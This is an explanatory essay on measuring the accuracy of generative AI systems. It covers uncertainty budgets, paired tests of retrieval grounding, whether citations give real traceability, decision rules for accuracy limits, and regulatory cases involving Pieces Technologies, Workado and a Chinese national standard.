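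But JCGM expects a Type B evaluation to draw on comparatively reliable information. An engineer judging how far a voltmeter has drifted since its last calibration has the manufacturer's specification and experience with similar voltmeters, while the tester of a new chatbot has nothing comparable. The tester may also work for the provider, which benefits from reporting a small uncertainty. According to JCGM, the quality of a stated uncertainty depends on the "understanding, critical analysis, and integrity" of the people who assign it, which are hard to rely on when a company assesses its own product.

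The tester can make the judgement easier to check by breaking it into parts. In Sánchez's audit, GPT-5.6 Sol did about 15 points worse on questions that combined several documents than on chart questions. If the share of document questions is 20 percentage points higher in real use than in the test, accuracy will be 3 points lower. Someone who disagrees with the limit of 3.5 points can then dispute the 15-point gap or the 20-point difference in share. This reasoning may also show whether the test score is too high or too low. Real questions are probably messier than test questions, and if the tester expects them to lower accuracy by 3 points, the tester should lower the score from 88.2% to 85.2% instead of widening the interval around 88.2%.

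The report of the test should also show how much depends on the judgement:

| Judged entry for mismatch | Combined uncertainty | Interval with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignored) | 2.4 points | 83% to 93% |
| 1.0 point | 2.6 points | 83% to 93% |
| 2.0 points | 3.1 points | 82% to 94% |
| 4.0 points | 4.7 points | 79% to 98% |

The interval hardly changes if the true entry is 2 points or less. At 4 points, it is so wide that the test shows little more than that the system is usually right. The judgement is therefore defensible as a provisional figure if the tester gives reasons for it and reports it separately. It is not a good basis for claiming 95% confidence, and JCGM reserves the term "confidence interval" for intervals based entirely on Type A evaluations.

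JCGM recommends collecting more data when an uncertainty component whose limits were set by judgment contributes significantly to the total. Here, having experts mark the answers to 300 random questions from real users would give a standard uncertainty of about 1.9 points, compared with 3.1 for the whole uncertainty budget. This would need no grader, and the sample would reflect users' own wording and choice of topics. The experts could still make mistakes, and a provider can collect real questions only once people are using the system, with due care for their privacy. The tester could use the 300 questions to measure the mismatch once, then rely on the cheaper test for later versions, checking occasionally whether the mismatch had changed.

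### Differences too small to detect

*Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) applies the concept of *resolution*, the smallest change an instrument can detect, to benchmarks. For example, a shop scale that displays weight in 5 g steps can't show which of two apples is 1 g heavier. The paper examines WS353, a list of 353 word pairs that 13 to 16 people had rated for similarity from 0 to 10. Researchers used the average ratings as an answer key for systems that judge similarity.

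To find the resolution, Welty and colleagues showed new raters two word pairs at a time and asked which was more similar, or whether they were equally similar. The new raters' choices agreed with the original ratings 95% of the time only when the ratings were at least 1.8 points apart. The ratings were closer than that in 46% of all possible comparisons between word pairs, according to the paper's counts. Ranking systems by how well they reproduce the exact order of the list therefore rewards them partly for matching noise.

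Welty and colleagues compared four published systems with scores from 0.739 to 0.841, where 1 means perfect agreement with the order of the average ratings. When they scored the systems against each rater separately, the scores varied so much between raters that no difference between two systems was statistically significant. They concluded that the benchmark could not be used to distinguish the four systems.

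That conclusion is probably too strong. Their test treated the scores of two systems as unrelated, although the same raters had judged both. A rater with unusual opinions lowers every system's score, but comparing the systems rater by rater removes this effect. The four systems also kept the same order when Welty and colleagues repeated the ratings with new people. The idea of resolution is still sound, but a comparison of two systems can often detect differences smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

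Errors that tend to go in the same direction add up in a total but partly cancel in a difference. According to Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), the correlation between leading models' marks on the same questions is usually between 0.3 and 0.7. If two models' scores each have a standard error of 1 point, the standard error of their difference is 1.4 points when the models answer different questions, and 1.0 point when they answer the same questions and their marks have a correlation of 0.5.

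Miller shows how much this matters with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought scores higher on two of three tests, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and Galleon scores higher on the third by 2.5. But only Galleon's lead, on a test with 5,000 questions, is statistically significant. Miller also calculates that, under reasonable assumptions, a test needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. With 198 questions and one answer to each, the smallest difference a test could detect as reliably is 13.2 points. Ten answers per question reduce that to 7.5.

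In the running example, using the grader increases the smallest difference between systems that the test can detect. Suppose a second system takes the same 1,000 questions, the correlation between the two systems' marks is 0.5, and experts check the grader separately for each system. Even if the effects of wording, answer key and mismatch cancel completely, the difference between the corrected scores has a standard uncertainty of about 2.6 points. The systems would have to be about 5 points apart before a customer could be reasonably sure that the higher-scoring one was better. A provider that advertised 90.4% against a competitor's 88.2% would be claiming a difference too small for this test to detect.

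## Does retrieval grounding make answers more factual?

With retrieval grounding, a model answers from fetched documents. The Hangzhou court counted this as reasonable care, and sellers of legal research tools have promoted it as a cure for hallucinations. In recent tests, it raised one model's share of correct answers by 50 percentage points and lowered another's by 5.

### From a question to a cited answer

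Suppose a user asks a medicines chatbot for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. The system turns the question into a search query, and a search program returns the best-matching passages from the web or a fixed collection of documents. Some search programs match words, while others use *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model calculates for each text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system adds the passages to the model's input, and the model generates an answer. The system attaches citations while the model generates the answer or afterwards. In *agentic search*, the model decides whether to search, which results to open and whether to search again for more information.

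Every step of retrieval grounding can fail, and the model may not search at all. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) gave several models a search tool and questions that they could rarely answer from memory. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast used the tool on 90–92% of these questions, but a Mistral model used it on only 20%.

A search may also find nothing useful, because a passage can resemble a question without answering it. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes a search on whether poison ivy is contagious that returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy. For *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues asked a legal research tool for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool offered a case that a different judge had decided, probably because the plaintiff's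 name was William Luther.

Sometimes the search finds a relevant page that is false or out of date. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal, and told it the date was 8 August 2026. Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's own website. But Enrique Lores had become CEO on 1 March.

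Even a correct and current source doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A legal tool that Magesh and colleagues tested cited a US Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the court decided. It also claimed that a Nebraska court had reversed the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do. A citation also may not support the claim it is attached to. In the medical evaluation, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that used this dose but didn't examine whether it was safe.

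### Groundedness is one factor in factuality

An answer is *grounded* if the source text given to the model supports its claims, whether or not that text is true. If a website gives the wrong year for a bridge's opening, an answer that repeats the year is grounded but false. If the website doesn't mention the year and the model supplies the right one from memory, the answer is true but not grounded.

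A simple formula shows how groundedness contributes to accuracy. Let s be the chance that the retrieved passages suffice to answer the question, f the chance that the answer follows them, and v the chance that they are true. Let g be the chance that the answer is right when the passages don't suffice. Then

accuracy = s × f × v + (1 − s) × g

With the invented values s = 0.85, f = 0.95, v = 0.97 and g = 0.30, accuracy is 0.783 + 0.045, or about 83%. The provider could report 95% groundedness for this system even though about one answer in six is wrong. The formula slightly underestimates accuracy, because an answer that departs from the passages may still be correct based on what the model learned in training. It also treats the factors as independent, although obscure subjects probably have both fewer relevant pages and less reliable ones.

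If the retrieved passages fully supported every answer, this system's accuracy would rise by only 4 percentage points, and if every source were true, it would rise by 2. Finding sufficient passages for 95% of questions instead of 85% would add 6 points. If the system ran a search for only 20% of questions, as the Mistral model did, and answered 30% of the rest correctly, its accuracy would fall to 41%.

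Two well-known rankings mainly measure f. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of tests that includes one of them, FACTS Grounding. Each FACTS Grounding task includes a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to answer only from it, and other models then check whether the answer agrees with the document. Vectara, which sells retrieval software, ranks models by how well their summaries agree with the source texts, and has moved to a larger and harder set of texts. In both rankings the tester supplies a suitable document, so s is close to 1. Neither checks v, so a model that faithfully summarised an article with a false date would lose no marks.

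A model with a higher groundedness score can be worse at looking up facts. Of the 15 models that Cheng and colleagues compared in December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest groundedness score, 74%, but correctly answered only 64% of the questions in a separate web-search test. OpenAI's o3 had the second-lowest groundedness score, 36%, but answered 75% correctly. This may be partly because the groundedness test requires long answers and the search test requires short ones.

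### How to isolate the effect of retrieval

To find out what retrieval contributes, a tester gives the same model the same questions twice, once with retrieval and once without, and keeps the instructions and settings the same. Suppose 500 questions produce this result:

| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right without retrieval | 315 | 35 |
| Wrong without retrieval | 60 | 90 |

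Accuracy rises from 350 right answers (70%) to 375 (75%). The whole gain of 5 points comes from the 60 answers that retrieval corrected, minus the 35 that it spoiled. The standard error of the gain is

√(60 + 35 − 25²/500) / 500 = 0.019, or 1.9 points

so the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 9 points. If the tester had given each version 500 different questions, the standard error would have been 2.8 points, and the interval would have included zero.

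The tester should also examine the 35 answers that went from right to wrong. If retrieval mostly corrected dates but introduced errors in doses, the product has become more dangerous even though it is more accurate overall. Some of the 95 changes may have nothing to do with retrieval. Running the version without retrieval twice would show how many answers change anyway.

Many published figures don't isolate the effect of retrieval. Cheng and colleagues report that GPT-5 mini answered 16% of questions correctly from memory in one test and 68% correctly with a search tool in another. The 52-point difference doesn't measure the effect of search, because the tests used different questions and Google's researchers had removed from the search test every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. On one group of search questions, apparently before this filtering, Gemini models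 of the time scored 30% without search and 38% with it.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a new language model, compares a smaller model that could search with a larger one that could not. The smaller model did much better on short factual questions. This result is useful to a developer choosing between paying for a larger model and paying for search, but it doesn't show how much search would help either model.

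### Large gains on some questions, almost none on others

Several tests from 2026 do compare a model with itself. The questions in *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) included lookups in the official list of dangerous goods for sea transport. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) used French trivia. Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WildSEEK*, used factual questions that people had really asked chatbots. The scores for users' questions are average factuality scores from an automatic fact-checker, and the others are shares of right answers:

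| Model | Questions | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Dangerous goods list | 32% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | French trivia | 47% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | French trivia | 51% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Users' questions | 87% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | Users' questions | 89% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Users' questions | 88% | 85% |

Most of this pattern follows from the formula. Few models have memorized every entry in a list of dangerous goods, but the list is on the web, so g is low and s is high. On users' questions, the models were already right most of the time, so search could add little. The benefit also depends on how well a model uses search, as the trivia results show. Llama did slightly better than Qwen without search and much worse with it, perhaps because it wrote poorer search queries.

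Search helps most with facts that changed after a model's training. Walters and colleagues collected 225 such facts, including new chief executives, football transfers and revised drug labels, and asked seven configurations of language models whether claims were accurate. Turning on search, with the same fixed results for every configuration, raised accuracy by 27 to 42 points. But they chose facts that the models could not have learned in training, so a provider shouldn't expect such a gain on ordinary questions.

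The small effects on users' questions are less certain than they appear in the table. Ceron and colleagues used a fact-checker that searches Google and has GPT-5.4 Mini judge the evidence, so its mistakes could hide a gain or loss of a few points. Only Gemini's improvement was statistically significant. The significance test checked only for improvements, so it can't show whether Claude's decline was more than chance, and it ignored that both conditions used the same questions. The questions dated from 2023 to 2025, which probably favoured answering from memory, since current users also ask about last week's events.

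Search can also be expensive. In the dangerous-goods test, it raised GPT-5.4 Mini's score by 50 points but multiplied its cost by 45. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by less than 6 points and multiplied its cost by 538.

### Why more text can make an answer worse

Kim and colleagues examined where a medical retrieval system loses accuracy. They had GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answer 200 questions with and without retrieval. Half the questions came from patients and half were in the style of US medical licensing exams. Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 judgements about the retrieved passages, the citations and the answers.

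With retrieval, the share of answers that the experts judged factual fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. Only 22% of the 16 top-ranked passages contained something a good answer needed, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 did.

GPT-4o's fall of 6 points is 12 answers out of 200, which could be chance. In a paired test, it would be statistically significant only if retrieval changed the verdict on at most 38 answers in total. The experts also agreed only moderately about factuality. Kim and colleagues' larger tests with the newer GPT-5.4 provide stronger evidence. The same kind of retrieval lowered its accuracy by 2.6 points on 2,374 medical exam questions, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 3.9, and by 5.0 points on 1,278 published clinical cases.

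Retrieval can make a strong model less accurate, because the model may follow a bad passage when its memory was right, and irrelevant passages may distract it. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time from memory. Retrieval finds sufficient passages for 40% of questions, and on the rest, useless passages lower the model's accuracy to 85%. If f × v is 0.92, as before, the model's overall accuracy is 0.40 × 0.92 + 0.60 × 0.85 = 0.88, about 2 points lower than without retrieval. Even if useless passages did no harm, retrieval would lower the accuracy of any model that was right more than 92% of the time from memory, because the model would be right on only 92% of the questions with sufficient passages.

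Retrieval can also make a model leave out facts it would otherwise include. The experts had listed the essential facts for each question. When the search found a passage for an essential fact but GPT-4o didn't cite it, the share of such facts that appeared in its answers fell from 63% without retrieval to 59% with it. When GPT-4o did cite the passage, the share rose from 64% to 67%. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of citing, because a model that cites a passage usually also mentions what is in it. The losses are still a concern, since a patient is unlikely to notice that a warning is missing.

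Retrieved passages that don't contain enough information to answer a question can also make a model less likely to decline it. *Sufficient Context* (2024), by Hailey Joren and colleagues, classifies questions by whether the retrieved passages are sufficient to answer them, and answers by whether they are correct, declined or hallucinated. Google's Gemma model answered 10% of questions wrongly when it received no passages and 66% when it received insufficient ones, because it declined much less often. The larger commercial models of the time did well with sufficient passages, but they also tended to answer wrongly instead of declining when the passages were insufficient. These models are now old, but the distinction is still useful. A developer should work on the model if it answers wrongly with sufficient passages, and on the search if the passages are insufficient.

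Walters and colleagues tested retrieval grounding with outdated claims about sports. Gemma-4-31B accepted 14 of 50 claims when it had to find the right page among search results, and in all 14 cases it had opened no page. When the researchers put the right page into its input, it accepted none. The smaller Qwen3-8B accepted 8 of 49 claims with the page in its input, down from 16 when it had to find the page itself.

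To see why, Walters and colleagues looked at the series of layers that Qwen3-8B's calculations pass through before it produces a token. In the failed cases, a player's new club was ahead of the old one at the start of the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few. The page had influenced the calculation without changing the answer. They acknowledge that this describes the failure but doesn't establish its cause.

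Better retrieval reduces these problems. Kim and colleagues had a model reason about each question before searching, and trained a filter on the experts' judgements to remove irrelevant passages. With these changes, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.6 points higher on the exam questions than without retrieval. GPT-4o gained only 0.5 points, and GPT-5.4 still scored 1.0 point lower than without retrieval, though both differences could be due to chance. Reasoning first can also misdirect the search. In one child's case, the model's reasoning pointed to a parvovirus infection, so it searched for that and never found evidence for the correct diagnosis, a tick-borne disease called ehrlichiosis.

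Kim and colleagues conclude that developers should compare a retrieval system with the same model without retrieval, and repeat the comparison whenever the model, search program, documents or intended use changes. Their results support this advice, since the same kind of retrieval helped one model and harmed another. They also point out that medical benchmarks rarely cover the information for which retrieval is most useful, such as new guidelines, a hospital's own rules and a patient's records. Training can't supply this information, so a slightly lower score on exam questions is a poor reason to turn retrieval off in a hospital.

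### Is a citation a traceability link?

A citation seems to make a claim traceable because it connects the claim to a document that someone can inspect. But Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, warn that citations can "simulate traceability". They suggest asking whether the source exists, supports the particular claim and is adequate for the user's purpose.

Retrieval makes invented sources less likely but doesn't rule them out. In Kim and colleagues' evaluation, 11% of GPT-4o's references and 35% of Llama's didn't match any retrieved passage. Of those they checked by hand, the researchers couldn't confirm the existence of 13% of GPT-4o's and 77% of Llama's.

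Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder than checking whether the source exists. SourceCheckup, an automatic method for medical answers, splits an answer into statements, downloads the cited pages and uses a model to compare the statements with the pages. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), the first paper on the method, counts a statement as supported if any source in the same answer supports it. This standard is generous, because a reader may have to open every link to find the right one. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, had doctors check the method's verdicts. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements were not supported by its sources, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. An unsupported statement may still be true, so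 these figures don't measure factuality.

Answers can become more accurate while their linked sources support them less often. When Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on SimpleQA, the share of accurate results rose from 85% in October to 91% in February, after Google upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, according to a New York Times report that the Miami Herald reprinted. But The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the linked pages didn't fully support 37% of the correct answers in the earlier test and 56% in the later one. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% to 40%, so users who checked the links could fully confirm fewer answers.

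A source can also exist and support the claim but be the wrong authority. One of the legal tools stated a rule on abortion from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tool linked to a real, still-valid case that described the old rule. For this reason, Magesh and colleagues count an answer as grounded only if it cites the law that applies. A computer scientist would normally call the tool's answer grounded because it matches the retrieved text.

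More fundamentally, citations differ from traceability because a calibration chain records how someone obtained a result, whereas a system can write a claim from memory and look for a supporting page afterwards. Walters and colleagues cite an experiment with one open model in which up to 57% of citations were of this kind, though the experimenters had altered the documents to provoke this behavior. Such a citation can still be useful as an independent check, but it doesn't show where the claim came from.

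In a narrow use, a citation can come close to a traceability link. A medicines chatbot could quote the sentence that gives the dose in the official leaflet, name the section and version, and keep a copy of the leaflet as it was when the system answered. Its provider could have experts check a random sample of citations and publish the share that support their claims, which would be equivalent to a stated uncertainty. The chain would end at the leaflet, which would be appropriate if the law treats the leaflet as the authority on the dose. An ordinary link to a web page provides none of this, and the page may change after the system answers.

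Ordinary citations still let a reader catch some errors. When Walters and colleagues asked for a source and received an outdated answer, the cited page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 cases, compared with only 6 of 694 citations for up-to-date answers. Anyone who opened the links would have discovered most of the outdated answers. But links may also discourage checking. Ceron and colleagues cite studies in which people trusted answers more when web search was present, and Peng and Feng suggest that seeing a citation may be enough to stop a reader from looking further. They note that their framework is untested, but it identifies what a tester should measure, such as how often users open the sources and whether they then notice a mismatch.

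### What may a provider conclude from each test?

Audits of finished products measure something different from paired tests. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union, reports a large audit in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages. The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing problems in 31%, according to *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, a summary by AIB, an international broadcasters' association. The figure closest to an error rate is the 20% of answers with major accuracy issues, such as invented details or outdated information.

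Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, but the EBU attributes this largely to poor sourcing, so the figure doesn't mean that three quarters of the answers were false. Broadcasters also compete with the assistants for readers and may judge missing credit more severely than a reader would. The audit is good evidence that these products made many mistakes about news in 2025. It can't show whether search caused the mistakes or prevented more, because the journalists didn't test the same models without search.

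Magesh and colleagues' audit of legal tools has a similar limit. In spring 2024 they put 202 questions, which they had registered in advance, to three tools with retrieval and to GPT-4 without it. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete or declined | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
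| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers than Lexis+ AI, and nearly half of those contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. This difference doesn't appear in the last column, where the two tools look equally safe. The tools have changed since the test, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon afterward.

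All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which is some evidence that they were safer for lawyers than a general chatbot. It is weaker evidence that retrieval made the difference, because the tools also had their own instructions and filters, and the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. That instruction may have led it to answer questions it would otherwise have declined. Only the companies could have tested the effect of retrieval directly, by running the same tools with it turned off.

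A provider should therefore match what it says about retrieval to the kind of test it has run:

| Evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|
| The same model on the same questions, with and without retrieval | Retrieval reduces errors on questions like these, if the interval excludes zero |
| Answers from documents that the tester supplies | The model usually keeps to the text it receives |
| A check of cited pages against the claims | Readers can confirm this share of claims from the links |
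| An audit of the finished product | The product makes this many errors, whatever the contribution of retrieval |
| The presence of a search tool or links | Neither fewer errors nor better support |

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues argue that this could be true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real legal documents. A tool could meet that standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the decision on school segregation, in reply to every question.

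## What evidence would show that a system meets an accuracy limit?

Suppose a law required at least 85% of a generative system's answers to be right. The system in the running example scored 88.2%, and its uncertainty budget gave a standard uncertainty of 3.1 points. The score is therefore 3.2 points above the limit, or 1.03 standard uncertainties. If the measurement error follows a bell curve and the tester knows nothing else about the system, there is about a 15% chance that its true accuracy is below the legal limit.

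### Who bears the risk near the limit?

Someone has to decide in advance whether a 15% chance is acceptable. A *decision rule* states how a tester accounts for uncertainty when comparing a result with a limit. JCGM 106, a separate guide on such rules, distinguishes between the *consumer's risk* of accepting something that doesn't meet the limit and the *producer's risk* of rejecting something that does.

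Under *simple acceptance*, the tester passes every system that scores 85% or more. This rule is also called "shared risk" because both sides bear the consequences of wrong decisions. If a score is right at the limit, either decision has about a 50% chance of being wrong.

Moving the pass mark away from the legal limit lowers one risk but raises the other. The gap between the pass mark and the limit is called a *guard band*. With *guarded acceptance*, the pass mark is stricter than the limit. Keeping the consumer's risk to 5% for any accepted system requires a pass mark of 85 + 1.645 × 3.1, or about 90.1%. The default guard band in ISO 14253-1, an international standard for checking manufactured parts, is two standard uncertainties. That would put the pass mark at 91.2% and the consumer's risk at 2.3% or less.

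*Guarded rejection* moves the pass mark the other way, so that the tester rejects a system only on clear evidence. JCGM's example is a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%, used where the speed limit is 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue a ticket only if the radar reads about 107 km/h or more. At 95% confidence, the tester would reject the generative system only if it scored below 79.9%.

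The table shows how the three rules apply to two invented systems, one slightly below the limit and one slightly above it, assuming that all 3.1 points are due to chance.

| Rule | Score needed | Chance that a system with 83% true accuracy passes | Chance that a system with 88% true accuracy fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 85.0% | 26% | 17% |
| Guarded acceptance | 90.1% | 1% | 75% |
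| Guarded rejection | 79.9% | 84% | less than 1% |

Guarded acceptance protects users but puts a heavy burden on providers. The system in the running example would fail even though it is 85% likely to comply. Guarded rejection protects providers, especially when the test is imprecise. If the uncertainty were 6 points instead of 3.1, the tester could reject only systems that scored below about 75%. A provider that runs its own test under this rule therefore has no reason to make the test more precise.

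Guarded acceptance gives the provider the opposite incentive. If experts marked answers to 300 real questions, giving a standard uncertainty of 1.9 points, the pass mark would fall to 88.1% and a score of 88.2% would just pass.

Simple acceptance works well when the uncertainty is small, so legal metrology limits the uncertainty. In JCGM's example, an inspector may use simple acceptance only if the expanded uncertainty is at most a third of the maximum permissible error. The greengrocer's scale meets this condition, with an expanded uncertainty of ±0.5 g and a maximum permissible error of ±2.5 g. By analogy, a law that permits 15% wrong answers would allow an expanded uncertainty of up to 5 percentage points. The running example has an expanded uncertainty of 6.2 points, so its test isn't precise enough for simple acceptance.

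An authority could reasonably require a provider to show that a medicines chatbot meets the limit before selling it, but fine the provider only if the authority can show that the chatbot falls short. With an uncertainty of 3.1 points, a score between 79.9% and 90.1% would not be enough to show either.

These calculations assume that the tester has corrected the score for every known systematic effect. If the tester expects real users' questions to lower accuracy by 3 points, the corrected score is 85.2%, and the chance that the true value is below the limit rises from 15% to nearly half. JCGM also restricts its procedures to items with a single measurable property that has an essentially unique true value. A generative system meets that condition only once someone has defined accuracy as narrowly as in the medicine leaflet example.

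### The cost of proving that an error is rare

An 85% accuracy limit is too low for errors that could kill someone. A law or a hospital might require those errors to occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers, or even 1 in 100,000. The most favourable evidence a test can produce is a run of checked answers with no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The last column below assumes a doctor needs five minutes to check each answer.

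| Rate to rule out | Error-free checks needed | Doctor's time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 25,000 hours, or about 15 working years |

If the checks in the last row find one error, the number needed rises to about 474,000. A system that meets the limit could also fail the test. If its true error rate is 1 in 200,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 checks without an error. To have a 95% chance, it would need an error rate of about 1 in 6 million.

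Doctors also miss errors. If they notice only 80% of serious ones, the provider needs 375,000 checks instead of 300,000. The provider could avoid most of this work by having a model screen the answers and doctors read only the suspicious ones, but the provider would then need to know what share of serious errors the model catches. It could plant errors in some answers and count how many the model finds, though planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

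Disproving such a claim takes a much smaller sample than proving it. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 answers would have about a 1% chance of containing at least one serious error. A customer who finds one therefore has good reason to doubt the claim, and finding two would practically rule it out.

### Pieces and Workado

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells a generative system that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. According to the Texas Attorney General's press release on a settlement with the company (2024), at least four major Texas hospitals were giving it patient data in real time, and an investigation found its accuracy figures "likely inaccurate".

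Pieces had produced enough summaries to test the claim. By September 2024 it had generated more than 5.4 million, so the 300,000 checks would have covered about one in eighteen. But having a doctor check a summary against the patient's record takes much more work than generating one. The summaries also weren't independent, because a system that misreads a patient's allergy in one summary may repeat the mistake in the next. In an August press release, Pieces Technologies (2023) reported its first million summaries, for more than 72,000 patients, or about 14 per patient on average.

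The same press release gave the severe hallucination rate as "<.001" in one place and less than 0.1% in another, both of which mean fewer than 1 in 1,000. The later advertising used "<.001%", which is a hundred times lower. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 error-free checks, and ruling out 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000. The company's chief executive expected to reach less than 1 error in 1 million summaries. Even if doctors had checked the first million summaries and found no errors, they could only have ruled out rates above about 3 in a million.

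A reader of the advertisement also needed to know what "severe" meant. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) gives the example of a summary that wrongly states that a patient was vomiting. This error is serious because it could lead to the wrong care. The same false statement about the patient's wife would probably do no harm, unless the doctor suspects an infection and wants to know whether others in the household are ill. Omitting an allergy from a summary could also cause harm, but an omission is not a hallucination. Because people supervised Pieces' system, a definition should state whether an error counts if a supervisor corrects it before the summary reaches a doctor.

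According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), the settlement requires Pieces, for five years, to disclose what any advertised accuracy metric means and how it calculated the figure, or to hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations and about misuses that make errors more likely. A hospital that learns how many summaries were checked can do the 3/n calculation itself.

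The settlement doesn't establish that the advertised rate was false. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces denied wrongdoing, maintained that it had represented its hallucination rate correctly and paid no penalty. It also objected that the industry still had no system for classifying hallucinations by risk. That complaint is fair, but it makes a claim of 1 in 100,000 harder to defend, because the rate depends on how hallucinations are classified.

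The second case concerned Workado, which sold a tool for judging whether a person or an AI system had written a text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The tool's accuracy is simpler to measure because it classifies text instead of generating answers. A tester can build a reliable answer key by collecting texts of known origin. The Federal Trade Commission's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) reports that the underlying model was right about only 53% of non-academic AI-generated texts, little better than chance. Testing 30 texts would have been enough to expose the 45-point gap.

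The complaint alleged that the model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers submitted marketing text. The 98% figure might therefore have been fair for essays. In the running example, the tester judged that the mismatch between test and real use was at most 3.5 points. In Workado's case it could have been more than ten times that, and testing on more essays would not have revealed it.

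The Federal Trade Commission approved the final order in August 2025. Workado may make an accuracy claim only if the claim isn't misleading and the company already has "competent and reliable evidence" for it. Workado must keep that evidence, which must be sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness. The proposed order also required the company to describe the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. It was to last 20 years, with some exceptions. Timeliness matters particularly for AI products because a test of last year's model may be weak evidence about this year's.

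The order names no sample size or confidence level. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), a law firm's note, points out that the standards for such evidence are still developing. It would be sensible to add a guard band, a margin that allows for measurement uncertainty. If a system scores 88.2% with a standard uncertainty of 3.1 points, its provider can claim with 95% confidence that the system's accuracy is at least 83.1%, so an honest advertisement would state "at least 83%".

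### A Chinese standard with pass rates

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, sets numerical criteria. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and supports the filing procedure for public generative services. GB/T marks a recommended standard, but providers have to take it seriously when regulators rely on it.

The standard requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be "qualified", meaning free of 31 listed risks. These include incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, intellectual property violations and defamation, but not errors such as a wrong date for a bridge. A separate clause on accuracy requires providers to use technical measures to reduce errors and bring outputs closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", but it sets no pass rate.

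Some false claims do count towards the 90%. A false accusation of murder could fall under defamation, and "false and harmful information" is a separate risk. Grossly inaccurate content is also on the list, but only for services with higher safety requirements, such as those providing medical or financial information. Even for those services, it may have little effect on the result, because the test bank must contain at least 2,000 questions and only 20 need to address gross inaccuracy. If a tester used a full bank of 2,000 and a medical chatbot failed all 20, its score would drop by one percentage point.

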